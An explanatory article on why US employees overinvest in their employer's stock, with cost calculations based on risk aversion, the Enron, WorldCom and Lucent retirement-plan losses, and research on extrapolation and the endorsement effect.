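# Employees' overinvestment in and optimism about their own employer's stock

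## Why holding an employer's stock is costly, and how much optimism would justify it

Employer stock, or company stock, means shares in the company a person works for. Close to 20% of private-sector workers in the United States own some, according to *Do Employee Share Owners Face Too Much Financial Risk?* (Kruse, Blasi and colleagues, 2019). Most of them own a little, but a minority own so much that a bad decade for the company could ruin their retirement. Economists have spent more than twenty years trying to work out why these workers own so much.

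Overinvestment means holding more employer stock than a reasonable estimate of its return and risk would justify. Optimism about the employer means expecting it to do better, or to be safer, than the evidence supports. Either can occur without the other. Someone whose employer pays retirement contributions in shares and forbids selling them may be badly overinvested while thinking the company mediocre, and a new recruit with no savings may think very highly of the company but own none of its stock. The size of a holding is therefore weak evidence of an employee's beliefs unless we know how the employee acquired the stock and how optimistic someone would have to be to choose that much of it freely.

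### How employees come to own the stock

Employees in the United States hold their employer's stock mainly through 401(k) plans, which are retirement accounts offered at work. *Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* (Purcell, 2003) explains that employees decide how much of their pay to contribute before income tax and choose investments from a menu, which often includes the employer's own stock. At retirement they get whatever the account holds, so they bear any shortfall that the employer would have to cover in a traditional pension. Many employers also add a match, which is money or stock in proportion to what the employee contributes.

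An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) is a retirement plan set up to hold employer stock, and the company normally contributes the shares. ESOPs covered 10.6 million employees in 2016. Outside retirement accounts, an employee stock purchase plan (ESPP) lets employees buy shares, usually at a discount. Stock options give the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, so they pay off only if the share price rises above that price.

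An employee may have a large holding of their employer's stock because they chose it from the plan's menu, because it arrived by default (for example, as a match made in shares that they could sell but never got round to selling), or because the employer requires them to keep it. In 2002, ESOP rules allowed a company to make participants keep its stock until age 55 or ten years of service, whichever came later.

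When most of the research began, employees often held company stock because their employer required it. Liang and Weisbenner (2002), in *Investor Behavior and the Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans*, collected filings from 994 listed companies for 1991 to 2000 and found that 48% of those offering a match required at least part of it to be in company stock. Mitchell and Utkus (2002), in *The Role of Company Stock in Defined Contribution Plans*, found that company stock made up 53% of plan assets where the employer directed its contribution into the stock, compared with 22% where employees could invest that contribution as they liked.

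The employer accounts for only part of the gap. Of that 53%, the match supplied 20 points, and employees' own voluntary contributions supplied the other 33. Employees who were required to take some stock also chose to hold more of it.

Only 3% of 401(k) plans offered company stock, but these plans belonged to the biggest employers, and Mitchell and Utkus estimated that about 23 million people had access to it through a retirement plan. Nearly 11 million of them held more than a fifth of their balance in it, and 5.3 million held more than 60%. Some of the most extreme cases are weak evidence of anyone's opinion of the company. Procter & Gamble's retirement programme had about 95% of its assets in the company's stock, but it combined an ESOP, a profit-sharing plan and a 401(k), and the company put its own stock into the first two.

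### Pay and stock fall together

An employee's largest asset is usually future pay, which already depends on the employer. Employees who also hold the company's stock can lose salary and savings together if it fails. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005), in *Are Empowerment and Education Enough?*, give the standard example of Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. A year earlier, 62% of its 401(k) money was in its own shares. Thousands of employees lost both their jobs and much of their retirement wealth in the collapse. Because of this risk, Liang and Weisbenner argue that under standard portfolio theory employees should put little or nothing into their employer's stock, even if it is an ordinary investment for everybody else.

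Pay and stock are less closely linked than Enron's collapse suggests. Kruse and colleagues cite evidence that companies with employee ownership survive longer than similar companies without it and cut fewer jobs in recessions, and that only 0.2% of ESOPs a year defaulted on their loans between 2009 and 2013. This evidence bears on how often employees lose both their jobs and their savings, but the loss is no smaller for those who do.

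### What a dollar in one stock is worth

Concentrating savings in an employer's stock hurts even an employee whose job is perfectly safe. Part of a stock's movement follows the whole market, and no shareholder can avoid it. The rest is firm-specific risk, which comes from events such as a failed product, a lawsuit or a fraud. These surprises mostly cancel out in a portfolio of hundreds of companies. Investors who hold such portfolios set the stock's price, and they don't demand extra return for firm-specific risk because it barely affects them. An employee with a concentrated holding bears that risk but earns the same expected return as they do.

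Estimating this cost requires a measure of how much a person dislikes risk. The usual measure is the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion, written g. The assumption is that a person would give up the same fraction of wealth to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it, whether rich or poor. At g = 2, a coin toss between doubling and halving one's wealth is worth the same as keeping 80% of it for sure, even though the average outcome is 125%. The sure amount, here 80%, is called the certainty equivalent.

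Now suppose all of a person's wealth sits in one investment with expected growth rate μ and yearly volatility s, and that returns follow the standard lognormal model. After T years each dollar has an average value of exp(μT). Its certainty equivalent is lower:

exp((μ − g·s²/2)·T)

In effect volatility takes g·s²/2 off the growth rate every year. The same expression holds for the market, with the market's volatility m in place of s. If the stock and the market have the same expected return, μ drops out when one is divided by the other, and a dollar in the stock is worth

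exp(−g(s² − m²)T/2)

of a dollar in the market. Take g = 2, a stock with 36% volatility, a market with 18%, and ten years. The squares are 0.1296 and 0.0324, and they differ by 0.0972. Multiplying by g and by T and halving gives 0.972, and exp(−0.972) is about 0.38. The employee holds a dollar of stock that is worth 38 cents to that employee.

The 38-cent estimate uses reasonable volatilities, but it is more sensitive to risk aversion. *The aggregate cost of equity underdiversification*, a study of Danish stocks, gives volatilities of 38% for one randomly chosen stock and 15.5% for the whole market, which would lower the estimate to 30 cents. If only risk aversion changes, the dollar is worth 62 cents at g = 1 and 14 cents at g = 4. In *Individual Decision Making and Investor Welfare*, Brennan and Torous (1999) used simulation, which is more elaborate than the short formula, and also found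 that poor diversification can be very costly.

However, their article also reports that an equally weighted portfolio of five randomly chosen firms could match the market portfolio's expected utility, because small firms had earned higher returns. Employees can't make much use of this, because it requires holding five firms and favoring small ones. Those with heavy 401(k) holdings of their employer's stock mostly worked for very large firms.

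### How much optimism would justify the holding

Few people have all their wealth in one stock, and some may have good reason to expect their company to do well. So we can ask what an employee would have to believe for a given holding to be sensible. *Company Stock and Pension Plan Diversification* (Ramaswamy, 2002) recounts that the economist Eugene Fama posed a version of this question about fund managers in 1972. He asked how much extra a manager's favourite stocks must return to make concentrating on them worthwhile.

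Suppose an employee keeps a share w of total wealth in employer stock and the rest in a market fund. Suppose also that the stock has a beta of 1, which means that it moves one for one with the market on average. Shifting money between the two then leaves market exposure unchanged and adds only firm-specific variance, v. With the volatilities above, v is 0.0972, the difference between the two squares. If the employee expects the stock to beat the market by a each year, the holding adds w·a to the portfolio's expected return and w²·v to its variance. The certainty-equivalent growth rate changes by

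w·a − g·w²·v/2

This is largest when its slope in w is zero, at

w = a/(g·v)

Written as a = g·w·v, the formula gives the extra annual return an employee must expect to justify a holding. At g = 2, a 25% share requires 2 × 0.25 × 0.0972, or about 4.9 percentage points a year, and a 62% share requires about 12 points.

A yearly margin is hard to judge intuitively, so the table also converts each belief into the chance that the stock beats the market over ten years. The last column is calculated as if the belief were wrong and the stock had no extra return. All figures assume g = 2 and v = 0.0972.

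| Share of wealth in employer stock | Extra return needed, points a year | Implied chance of beating the market over ten years | Worth of a fully diversified dollar if the extra return is zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 31% | 100 cents |
| 10% | 1.9 | 38% | 99 cents |
| 15% | 2.9 | 42% | 98 cents |
| 25% | 4.9 | 50% | 94 cents |
| 62% | 12 | 77% | 69 cents |
| 100% | 19.4 | 93% | 38 cents |

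The figure in the top row is only 31% because a few enormous winners pull up the average return, and most stocks fall short of it. Even a stock with exactly the market's expected return is therefore more likely than not to trail the market. On these assumptions, an employee who gives the company an even chance of beating the market is already fairly optimistic.

The cost in the last column rises with the square of the holding. Over a decade, a 10% holding costs only about a cent on the dollar, while a 62% holding costs 31 cents.

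The share w refers to total wealth, so a person with 62% of a 401(k) plan in the stock and an equal sum in diversified savings elsewhere has w = 31% and needs to expect about 6 points of extra return. If the person's future salary behaves like a 10% holding in the company, the required extra return rises by about 1.9 points, whatever the account contains. The required return is lower for a less volatile company. At 28% volatility, v is 0.046 and a 25% share needs only 2.3 points. The discount in a purchase plan doesn't count towards a if the employee may sell at once, because doing so secures the discount without any of the risk.

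These assumptions may also be too harsh. They imply that the median stock should trail the market by about 38% over ten years, but Petajisto (2023) finds a median ten-year shortfall of 7.9% for US stocks since 1926. For the gap to be that small, either the average stock earned more than the index (which would fit the small-firm result) or long-run firm-specific variance was well below 0.0972. Either would make a moderate holding less costly than the table suggests. This is less reassuring for employees of recently successful companies, because among stocks in the top fifth for the previous five years, the median shortfall over the next ten was 17.8%.

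### Meulbroek's larger estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of employer stock is higher than those in the table's middle rows. Meulbroek (2005), in *Company Stock in Pension Plans*, calculates that a dollar of company stock held for ten years is worth 58 cents to employees with a quarter of their assets in it, a loss of 42%. The certainty-equivalent formula gives a smaller loss for the same share, about 24 cents per dollar of employer stock. That figure is the loss of six cents per dollar of the whole portfolio divided by the 25 cents in employer stock, which accounts for all of the loss.

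Part of the difference is method. Meulbroek uses the Sharpe ratio, which is expected return above the safe rate divided by volatility, rather than a measure of personal risk aversion. As Ramaswamy explains, the cost is the discount on the share price that would give the employee the same Sharpe ratio as the market portfolio. Suppose the market is expected to earn 6 percentage points a year above the safe rate with 18% volatility, a ratio of one third. An employee with everything in one stock with 36% volatility would need to expect 12 points to match that ratio, but gets 6. Making up the missing 6 points a year for ten years takes a price cut of about 45%, which leaves 55 cents on the dollar.

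With a quarter of wealth in the stock, the same calculation gives a loss of about 19%, less than half of Meulbroek's 42%. Most of the gap must therefore come from Meulbroek's inputs (more volatile stocks or a higher reward for market risk than the round numbers used here), not from the Sharpe-ratio method being stricter.

An employee who likes risk has a low g, which shrinks the cost in the certainty-equivalent formula, and a real gambler might not care about it. Meulbroek's method provides a reply, which is that such a person should buy a diversified portfolio and borrow to invest more in it, because this gives a higher expected return for the same volatility. That works for anyone who can borrow cheaply, but for an ordinary 401(k) saver who can't, a risky single stock may be one of the few available ways to take a chance on a very large gain.

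Ramaswamy measures the cost a third way, as the price of insurance that pays the employee the better of two returns, the company stock's or a diversified index's. With the volatilities used here, a standard option formula puts the price of one year of cover at roughly 12 cents per dollar of stock. *Employee Investment Decisions about Company Stock* calls such insurance prohibitively expensive for plausible inputs. The price overstates the cost of poor diversification alone, because the buyer also keeps the full gain when the stock beats the index.

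### The case for holding some

Harry Markowitz, who shared the 1990 Nobel prize in economics for the theory of diversification, thought employees could hold some of their employer's stock. In 2010, he and two scholars of employee ownership, Joseph Blasi and Douglas Kruse, calculated that the best proportion of employer stock in an otherwise diversified portfolio could be as high as 8.33%. They judged that 10 to 15% would add little volatility and be "not too imprudent".

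The table supports their view of the cost. At 15%, an employee who is completely wrong about the company loses 2 cents on the dollar over ten years. However, the size of that loss doesn't show whether the holding is the best one available. In the formula, any w above zero requires some extra return, and a w of 8.33% requires about 1.6 percentage points a year at g = 2.

Few U.S. families exceed the 15% limit on employer stock, but exceeding it is common at certain companies. Kruse, Blasi and colleagues used the Federal Reserve's 2016 Survey of Consumer Finances to study 3,568 families in which someone worked for a private company. Of these, 15.3% held employer stock. The median holding was worth $6,000 and made up 3.1% of the family's net worth. Among the holders, 19.2% had more than 15% of their net worth in employer stock, and a further 4.9% had debts larger than their assets. The 19.2%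 represent about 2.25 million families, or 2.9% of all those with a private-sector employee. These are probably underestimates, since some people don't know that their retirement plan holds employer stock. In an earlier survey of 40,000 employees at 14 companies committed to employee ownership, 40% of stockholders were above 15%, even counting a spouse's wealth.

Kruse and colleagues go further and argue that the 15% limit shouldn't apply to stock that employees receive on top of normal pay. If the shares are "gravy", a family whose shares collapse is no worse off than if it had never had them. In the survey data, families with more employer stock in their pensions also had more of other pension assets, between about 43 and 89 cents for each dollar of stock. This fits the argument, but Kruse and colleagues caution that richer families may simply buy more stock.

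The gravy argument shows that giving employees shares doesn't make them poorer, but not that they should keep the shares. An employee who is free to sell could put the money in an index fund instead, so keeping gifted stock costs exactly as much as if they had bought it that morning. If selling is forbidden, the fact that an employee holds the stock is not evidence about their judgment. The survey also found that families were more often above 15% because of stock they owned directly (19.7%) than because of stock in pension plans (13.5%), and people are more likely to have bought direct holdings by choice.

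Ignorance of diversification doesn't seem to explain those purchases. Families with employer stock rated their willingness to take risks at 5.14 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.38 for other families. Those who owned it directly were more likely than non-owners to correctly answer that a single stock is less safe than a mutual fund. But the question was about single stocks in general, and a person can answer it correctly and still make an exception for their own employer.

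## Enron, WorldCom and Lucent: what happened to employees' retirement savings

At the end of 2000, Enron's 401(k) plan held about $2.1 billion, and Enron's shares traded near $83. *The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* (Purcell, 2002) reports that 62% of the plan's money was in employer stock, based on the plan's annual filing. Other figures range from 58%, from the benefits research institute EBRI, to 63%, from the Labor Department, as quoted in *Private Pensions* (Walker, 2002). At 62%, employees held nearly 16 million Enron shares, worth about $1.3 billion. Within a year, each share was worth less than a dollar.

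Enron's executives told staff for much of 2001 that the stock price would rise. Deborah Perrotta, a senior administrative assistant, recalled that the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told an all-employee meeting in February that the stock would reach $120 by the end of the year. Her account appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Retirement Insecurity* (2002), the record of a hearing held two months after the bankruptcy. Skilling resigned on 14 August. The chairman, Kenneth Lay, resumed the role of chief executive and emailed staff that performance had "never been stronger". Later that month Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned Lay that the company might collapse because of its accounting. On 27 August Lay announced a grant of stock options to staff and predicted a "significantly higher" price, and on 26 September he told them that the stock, then at about $27, was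 "an incredible bargain".

On 16 October Enron reported a quarterly loss of $638 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Dynegy, a rival energy company, agreed to buy Enron but withdrew on 28 November, and the shares fell below $1. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. The next day it fired about 4,500 people in Houston.

### How much of the loss came while employees could not sell

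For part of that autumn, employees could not move their retirement money out of Enron stock. Enron was transferring the plan's record-keeping from Northern Trust to Hewitt Associates, and record-keepers normally suspend trading during a transfer to check every account. People who held shares or options outside the plan could still sell them.

Witnesses, some of them under oath, disagreed about when employees were unable to change their investments. Northern Trust and Hewitt both said that employees could make changes until Friday 26 October and again from Tuesday 13 November. There were 11 trading days in between, the number that Enron's benefits manager, Mikie Rath, gave the Senate. The figure was ten in an Enron press release that CFO quoted.

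Some of the disagreement comes from Enron's own notices. A brochure mentioned 19 October, the day loans and withdrawals stopped, so an employee who read it quickly could have thought the whole account closed then. Enron also told staff at first that the suspension would last until 20 November. When it ended a week early, Perrotta got an email about a new plan website. She said the email didn't mention that she could trade again.

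The longest version comes from Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility that Enron owned. Miller (2002), in *Testimony of William D. Miller, Jr*, reports that his union's members began complaining on 27 September that they could see their accounts but not change them. Vigil (2001), a foreman at the utility, dated the trouble to 26 September. According to Hewitt's manager, investment changes would have stopped that day under an earlier timetable, which Enron had dropped in August. A setting left over from that timetable would explain the coincidence, but this is a guess. Miller also called access "very inconsistent" across the company, which sounds more like a faulty system than a freeze of the whole plan. Enron was replacing Northern Trust partly because of its poor service.

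The record-keepers' dates are the most credible for the plan as a whole. The table shows how much the choice of dates matters by giving each price drop as a share of the full fall from $83 to almost nothing.

| Version of the suspension | Price at start | Price at end | Share of the fall from $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record-keepers: 26 October to 13 November | $15.40 | $9.98 | 7% |
| Enron's first notice: 26 October to 20 November | $15.40 | $6.99 | 10% |
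| Brochure read as closing accounts early: 19 October to 13 November | $26.05 | $9.98 | 19% |
| Portland union: 27 September to 19 November | $25.25 | just under $7 | 22% |

Even on the union's dates, about 70% of the fall came before anyone reported trouble selling. Lieberman (2002), in *Retirement Insecurity*, his opening statement as the committee's chairman, similarly argued that the accounts were vulnerable before, during and after the suspension because they held so much of one stock. The suspension was still expensive for anyone who had held on until then, because the price fell by 35% between 26 October and 13 November.

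Enron considered postponing the transfer, and on 25 October, the day before trading stopped, Rath asked Northern Trust about moving it to January. Northern Trust suggested the end of March instead, and later that day Enron decided to go ahead with the transfer as scheduled. Cindy Olson, the head of human resources, testified that a lawyer had advised against postponement because about 11,000 participants worked elsewhere or had retired, and with the anthrax scare slowing the mail, they might not learn in time that they could still trade. Rath added that she would never have believed a forecast of bankruptcy. Both women had reason to defend the decision, but Rath also owned Enron stock and could not sell her plan shares either.

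After 13 November employees had another two weeks to sell their Enron stock before Dynegy withdrew, and Hewitt's manager said that many called to do so. But Rath told the senators that about 1,400 of the remaining employees were still buying the stock through the latest payroll, at about 39 cents a share. These purchases don't necessarily show faith in the company. Payroll purchases continue until someone cancels them, so some of the 1,400 had probably just left an old instruction in place.

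### Purchases, the match and the bar on selling

There are two conflicting figures for how much of the Enron stock employees had bought themselves. The better known, 89%, comes from a House committee memo quoted in PLANSPONSOR's *Enron Hearings to Consider Enron Impact* (2002). The memo credited the figure to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, but Purcell, who wrote the service's report, attributes the estimate to Enron and cites a New York Times article of 22 November 2001. Enron had an interest in a high figure because employees were already suing it, as Reuters' *401(k) investors sue Enron* reported on 26 November 2001.

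The other figure, one-third, comes from Rath's testimony to the House committee. Rath estimated that about 60% of the plan was in Enron stock and that only about a third of that stock came from company contributions, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Enron 401(k) Investigation Heats Up in House*. The 89% and the one-third are both estimates from Enron, and they may measure different things. The 89% leaves 11% for Enron's matching contributions, while "company contributions" could also include stock that employers had put in earlier. Rath said the "real" match in stock began only in 1998, although one company in the plan had offered a match before then.

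The match formula gives a rough check on the figure of 11% for the match's share of employees' Enron stock. According to Walker, Enron added 50 cents for each dollar an employee saved before tax, on savings of up to 6% of pay. If an employee put all their savings into Enron stock, the match would have supplied a third of the new stock for someone who saved 6% of pay, and a sixth for someone who saved the maximum of 15%. The match's share would have been even larger for employees who spread their own savings across several funds. The overall share could therefore be 11% only if employees also held a lot of Enron stock that they had bought before 1998 or with money moved from other funds. One worker told PBS's *401 chaos* of contributing about $150,000, or $200,000 with the match, which makes the match a quarter of the total.

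Employees' own purchases account for 55 of the plan's 62 percentage points in Enron stock by Enron's estimate, and about 41 by Rath's. Under either estimate, employees bought far too much of the stock themselves to blame the match alone. The plan also offered about 20 investments and let employees trade their own contributions daily. Knowledge at Wharton's *Post Enron Pension Reform Aims to Educate and Protect Employees* quotes Mitchell and Utkus as saying that much of the problem was voluntary.

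Employees may not have deliberately chosen to hold 62%. Enron's shares rose 1,400% in the 1990s, according to *Company stock slams 401(k)s* (Costello, 2001). Suppose an employee put 20% of an account into Enron at the start of the decade and the rest into a fund that grew fivefold, roughly as the US market did with dividends. By the end, the Enron shares would have been worth 3 times the original account and the fund 4 times, so Enron would have made up 43% of the account without any further purchase. The employee would have become overinvested by not selling, which requires less conviction than buying.

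Employees had to keep the stock they received as a company match until age 50, but they could sell their other shares. Miller says that Portland General employees could then sell a quarter of the matched stock each year, but that in October 2001 a union member noticed the handbook now allowed them to sell all of it. Miller listed eight employees with combined losses of about $2.9 million. Three of them, aged 53, 55 and 57, accounted for more than half of that sum, and each was old enough to have sold at least some matched stock. The rule did prevent younger employees from selling theirs, but it can't explain most of the losses on the list.

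### How Portland General's staff came to own Enron

Many Portland General employees never decided to invest in Enron. Since 1978, the utility had matched their savings with its own shares. When Enron completed its purchase of the utility in July 1997, it automatically converted all the Portland General shares they held into Enron stock. Miller complains that nobody told them they had exchanged shares in a stable utility for shares in a much riskier company.

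The Portland General employees don't seem to have felt much loyalty to Enron either. Miller told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that their loyalty had always been to Portland General, and that they were wary of the new owner from Texas. But the stock rose to about $80 by August 1999, when it split, and the new shares were above $80 by January 2001. Miller knew of 15 or 16 members who each had more than $1.3 million. The rising price and the bar on selling matched stock are enough to explain why they kept their shares.

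Portland General is therefore an exception to the usual story about Enron, in which employees bought the stock because they loved the company. Miller did think trust mattered in general, and expected even workers who received their match in cash to put 25 or 50% of their portfolios into company stock.

### What employees said they had believed

Perrotta said she had been "ecstatic and proud" to work at Enron and that staff thought the company was invincible. Tom Padgett, who had worked for Enron and its predecessors for about 30 years, told the House committee that employees like him were loyal and proud to be owners. He said the match and the $120 target had encouraged him to invest heavily. He lost a little over $600,000. Ken Kahloni, a former technology manager, told the Taipei Times (2001) that he had taken a pay cut two years earlier to work for what Enron called the "best company".

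The $120 target is the closest we have here to evidence of optimism about the employer, as opposed to overinvestment. Enron traded at around $80 early in 2001, so anyone who accepted the target expected a gain of about 50% within the year, far more than investors in general could have been expecting at that price. Thinking that Enron was an excellent company didn't set employees apart, because outside analysts were praising it too, as Perrotta pointed out.

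All these witnesses spoke after the loss. Some of the employees were suing and others wanted Congress to help them, so they had good reason to emphasize how completely they had trusted management. Employees who had sold in time had little reason to appear. People who have just lost their savings may also remember feeling more certain than they did.

Evidence of what people did at the time is better, though there is less of it. Perrotta and Rath, on opposite sides of the dispute over the suspension, both remembered staff giving Lay a standing ovation when he returned in August, after the shares had lost about half their value. Perrotta said she had expected things to turn around and hadn't worried much about the suspension beforehand. When Lieberman asked whether employees would have sold if they could, she said they wouldn't have kept the stock once Enron had declared its loss. Her answer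 is hard to test because the price was already collapsing in the eight trading days between that announcement and the suspension.

Olson sat on the committee that oversaw the 401(k) plan. She had sold $6.5 million of Enron stock over three years, much of it after a financial adviser told her that she was too emotionally attached to it. The adviser, she said, "had to almost pry it out of my hands". In August Watkins told her about the accounting allegations, but Olson still kept 3,000 shares in her ESOP until about 29 November, when she sold them for $2 each. She was a defendant in employees' lawsuits when she gave this account, but if it is accurate, she cut her exposure because she was advised to diversify, not because she had lost confidence in the company. Employees in the plan got no such personal advice. Enron held benefits fairs and invited financial advisers to speak, but Olson said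 the company feared that going further would break the law. Vigil, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Enron Retirement Plan Members Testify On Capitol Hill* (2001), could not recall anyone suggesting that employees diversify.

### What employees lost and recovered

Senator Susan Collins' *Safeguarding Employee Pension Plans* gives the usual estimate, that 15,000 employees lost $1.3 billion. That equals the value of all the Enron stock in the plan at the end of 2000, so the estimate appears to measure the loss from near the shares' peak price.

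Some other totals look too high. Costello reports that employees lost about $1 billion in six weeks, as the shares fell from the $30s to pennies. But 16 million shares at $35 were worth about $560 million, so that total must include other holdings or start from a higher price. Miller's "best guess" was that Portland General's 3,100 employees and retirees lost more than $800 million, which would mean that about 15% of the plan's members bore over 60% of its loss.

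The individual stories come from the worst cases. Charles Prestwood, a retiree, lost $1.3 million. Bill Quinlan, who had worked on a pipeline for 30 years, saw his account shrink from more than $1 million to about $10,000. Perrotta cited a poll in which 482 former employees had lost a total of $363 million, or about $750,000 each. But the plan had 20,795 participants, according to a Treasury report described by PLANSPONSOR. A loss of $1.3 billion spread over all of them averages about $63,000 each, which is still a terrible loss for someone who has also just lost a job.

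Losses measured from a stock's peak include gains that a diversified saver would never have had. If Quinlan had invested everything at the start of the 1990s and the stock had grown fifteenfold, the same money in a fund that grew fivefold would have reached about $330,000, so concentration cost him roughly that much rather than $1 million. Employees who bought near the peak had no earlier gains to lose.

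Lawsuits on behalf of the plan eventually recovered about $265 million before legal fees, or about 20% of the $1.3 billion loss.

### WorldCom and Lucent

WorldCom, a telephone company, had 32% of its retirement plan's assets in employer stock, compared with 62% at Enron. Its shares had traded above $60 in 1999. In June 2002 it disclosed that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses, and it filed for bankruptcy the following month, when its shares were worth pennies. Employees' lawsuits recovered about $50 million for the plan.

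WorldCom's 32% was still a large holding. Under the assumptions in the previous section, an employee with no other savings could justify it only by expecting the stock to beat the market by about 6 percentage points a year, roughly half the margin required for Enron's 62%.

Lucent Technologies, which made telephone equipment, never went bankrupt, but its shares fell from about $84 in December 1999 to less than $1 in 2002, a drop almost identical to Enron's. By the end of 2001, *The Danger in a One-Basket Nest Egg* (Oppel, 2001) described Lucent employees' accounts as drastically depleted. Many employees also lost their jobs, as the company cut more than half of its workforce to survive. Employees had sued in July 2001, months before Enron failed, and a settlement later returned $69 million to the plan.

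Employees who consider only whether their company might go bankrupt therefore overlook part of the risk to their savings. The telecommunications slump destroyed nearly all of Lucent's value, even though the company stayed in business. The Congressional Research Service (2003) names seven companies besides WorldCom and Lucent, including Nortel, Qwest and Rite Aid, where sharp falls in the share price had substantially reduced employees' retirement accounts.

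Lucent is an imperfect comparison because regulators later charged it with improperly booking about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year. But that was only a few percent of its sales, and false accounts explain much less of Lucent's collapse than of Enron's or WorldCom's.

### Deceived employees and deceived investors

Fraud makes it hard to say whether Enron's and WorldCom's employees were too optimistic, because their evidence was false. Someone who reads audited accounts showing large profits and concludes that the company is profitable has not made an error of judgment. An employee who believed Skilling's $120 figure may have trusted him too much, but that is a different mistake from misreading the facts. A General Motors executive mentioned in Stabile (2002), *Prepared Statement of Professor Susan J. Stabile*, is a better example of poor judgment. He took part in all the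 company's discussions with analysts about its prospects, kept investing heavily as the stock fell, and lost $160,000 of his retirement money. This is a single anecdote, and Stabile says she had seen no empirical work on loyalty as a motive.

The case for overinvestment is much stronger, because Enron deceived other investors too. Hawaii's pension system for state employees lost $11.3 million on Enron, which one of the state's senators described at the hearing as a small percentage of its portfolio. Like Perrotta, its managers did not know the accounts were false, but they had spread the money widely enough that the loss did little harm.

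These companies are discussed because their stocks collapsed, so we can't tell from them how often heavy investment in employer stock leads to disastrous losses. Purcell lists 16 large companies whose plans had a higher proportion of employer stock than Enron's, including Coca-Cola at 81% and General Electric at 77%. Most of their employees took a similar kind of risk but lost far less in those years than Enron's employees did.

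## Plan filings and surveys: how employees misjudge the stock's risk and return

In *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, Benartzi (2001) studied how employees of ordinary companies invest, using the 1993 filings of retirement plans at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Employees bought the most employer stock at companies whose stock had already risen the most.

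### Buying after a good decade

Benartzi measured discretionary contributions, the part of their retirement saving that employees choose how to invest. Balances are weaker evidence of what employees choose, because they also reflect price rises and stock the employer contributed. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Employees' Investment Decisions about Company Stock*, studied a company they call Alpha. In 1999, its employees put 17% of their discretionary contributions into employer stock but had 32% of their balances in it. Alpha made its matching contributions in stock and restricted employees from selling it, which explains part of the gap.

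Benartzi sorted the companies into five groups by their stock's return over the previous ten years. Employees put 10.37% of their discretionary contributions into employer stock in the group with the worst returns and 39.70% in the group with the best. The previous year's return, taken alone, made no significant difference. Liang and Weisbenner later confirmed the link between past returns and contributions using data from more companies and more years.

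We can translate these percentages into beliefs with the formula from the first section, a = g·w·v. Suppose the retirement account is an employee's only wealth and its contents match the contributions. With the same risk aversion and volatility as before (g = 2 and v = 0.0972), even the 10.37% share at the worst performers makes sense only for an employee who expects the stock to beat the market by 2.0 percentage points a year. The 39.70% share at the best performers requires an expected 7.7 points.

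That translation is valid only if the groups differ only in expected returns. But a company with a rising stock may also promote it harder to staff, and employees who have already made a lot of money on it may feel they can afford to gamble. The filings also give only totals for each plan, so they can't show whether most employees at the successful companies put in a bit more or a minority put in everything.

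### Did the favoured stocks do better afterwards?

Benartzi attributes employees' purchases of company stock after a good decade to excessive extrapolation, which means expecting past returns to continue when they do not predict future returns. To test whether the extrapolation was excessive, Benartzi checked whether the companies whose employees bought the most stock went on to earn higher returns, and found that contributions did not predict later performance.

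This was a weak test because it covered only 142 firms and the returns of single stocks are very noisy. The fifth of firms with the highest contributions and the fifth with the lowest would each contain about 28 firms. With firm-specific volatility of 31% a year (the square root of 0.0972), the difference between the two groups' average returns has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The stocks with the highest contributions would have had to beat those with the lowest by about 16 points in a year for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level.

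If the stocks employees favoured really did have an expected return 5.7 points higher (the gap between 7.7 and 2.0), a one-year comparison would detect that advantage only about one time in ten. Four years of returns would raise the chance to a little over one in four. A regression using all 142 firms would do somewhat better than a comparison of two groups, but the returns of companies in the same industry tend to move together, so 142 firms provide less information than 142 independent ones would. The test could have detected exceptional foresight and found none, but it can't rule out that employees knew something useful.

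A better reason to doubt that they did is that a ten-year return is public information. If it reliably predicted high returns, other investors would bid up the price until it stopped doing so. An employee could know things about the company that outsiders don't, but there's no obvious reason why that knowledge should match the stock's past return so closely. Also, as mentioned in the first section, US stocks with excellent five-year returns have typically gone on to trail the market by more than other stocks.

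### When the employer matches in stock

Benartzi also found that employees bought more employer stock when the company made its matching contributions in stock. They put 29% of their own contributions into the stock, compared with 18% when the match came in cash. Benartzi called this the endorsement effect, on the theory that employees take the company's choice of stock for the match as advice about what to buy.

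The difference is the opposite of what a sensible mix would require. Suppose a company adds 50 cents in stock for each dollar an employee saves. An employee who wants 18% of the total in employer stock needs only 27 cents of it out of $1.50. The match already exceeds that, so the employee should put nothing more into the stock. An employee who instead adds 29 cents has 79 cents of stock out of $1.50, or 53%, which happens to be the share Mitchell and Utkus found in plans where the employer directed its contribution into the stock.

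This comparison is between different companies, though, and those that match in stock may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, they may have a tradition of employee ownership, or executives who often talk about the share price. Such differences could lead employees to buy more of the stock themselves even if nobody took the match as advice. A cleaner test would be to follow one company that switched its match from stock to cash and see whether new employees then bought less of its stock.

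If the advice theory is right, employers themselves produce the optimism behind the endorsement effect. The mistake would be fairly reasonable, since employees might assume that the people who run the company know whether its stock is a good investment and would not choose a bad one for staff pensions. But a company can have reasons for matching in stock that are unrelated to whether the stock suits an employee's retirement account. The published version of the study by Choi and colleagues, *Employee Investment Decisions about Company Stock*, reviews several possible motives of this kind, such as raising morale or giving shares to people who will side with management in a takeover. The only one with much evidence behind it is the tax deduction companies can take for dividends they pay to certain employee ownership plans.

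### What employees say about risk

Contributions are only indirect evidence of beliefs, so researchers also surveyed employees. In 1999 the investment research company Morningstar surveyed 1,095 people. Those who rated their employer's past returns highly tended to expect high future returns, with a correlation of 0.52. This fits Benartzi's account, and the respondents probably followed investments more closely than the average employee does. However, both ratings are opinions, and someone who is fond of the company may overrate both its past and its future returns, which would produce a correlation without any extrapolation.

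The answers about risk are harder to justify. Only 16.4% of respondents thought their employer's stock was riskier than the overall market. Some stocks are less volatile than the market, but most can't be, because most firm-specific risk cancels out across the market.

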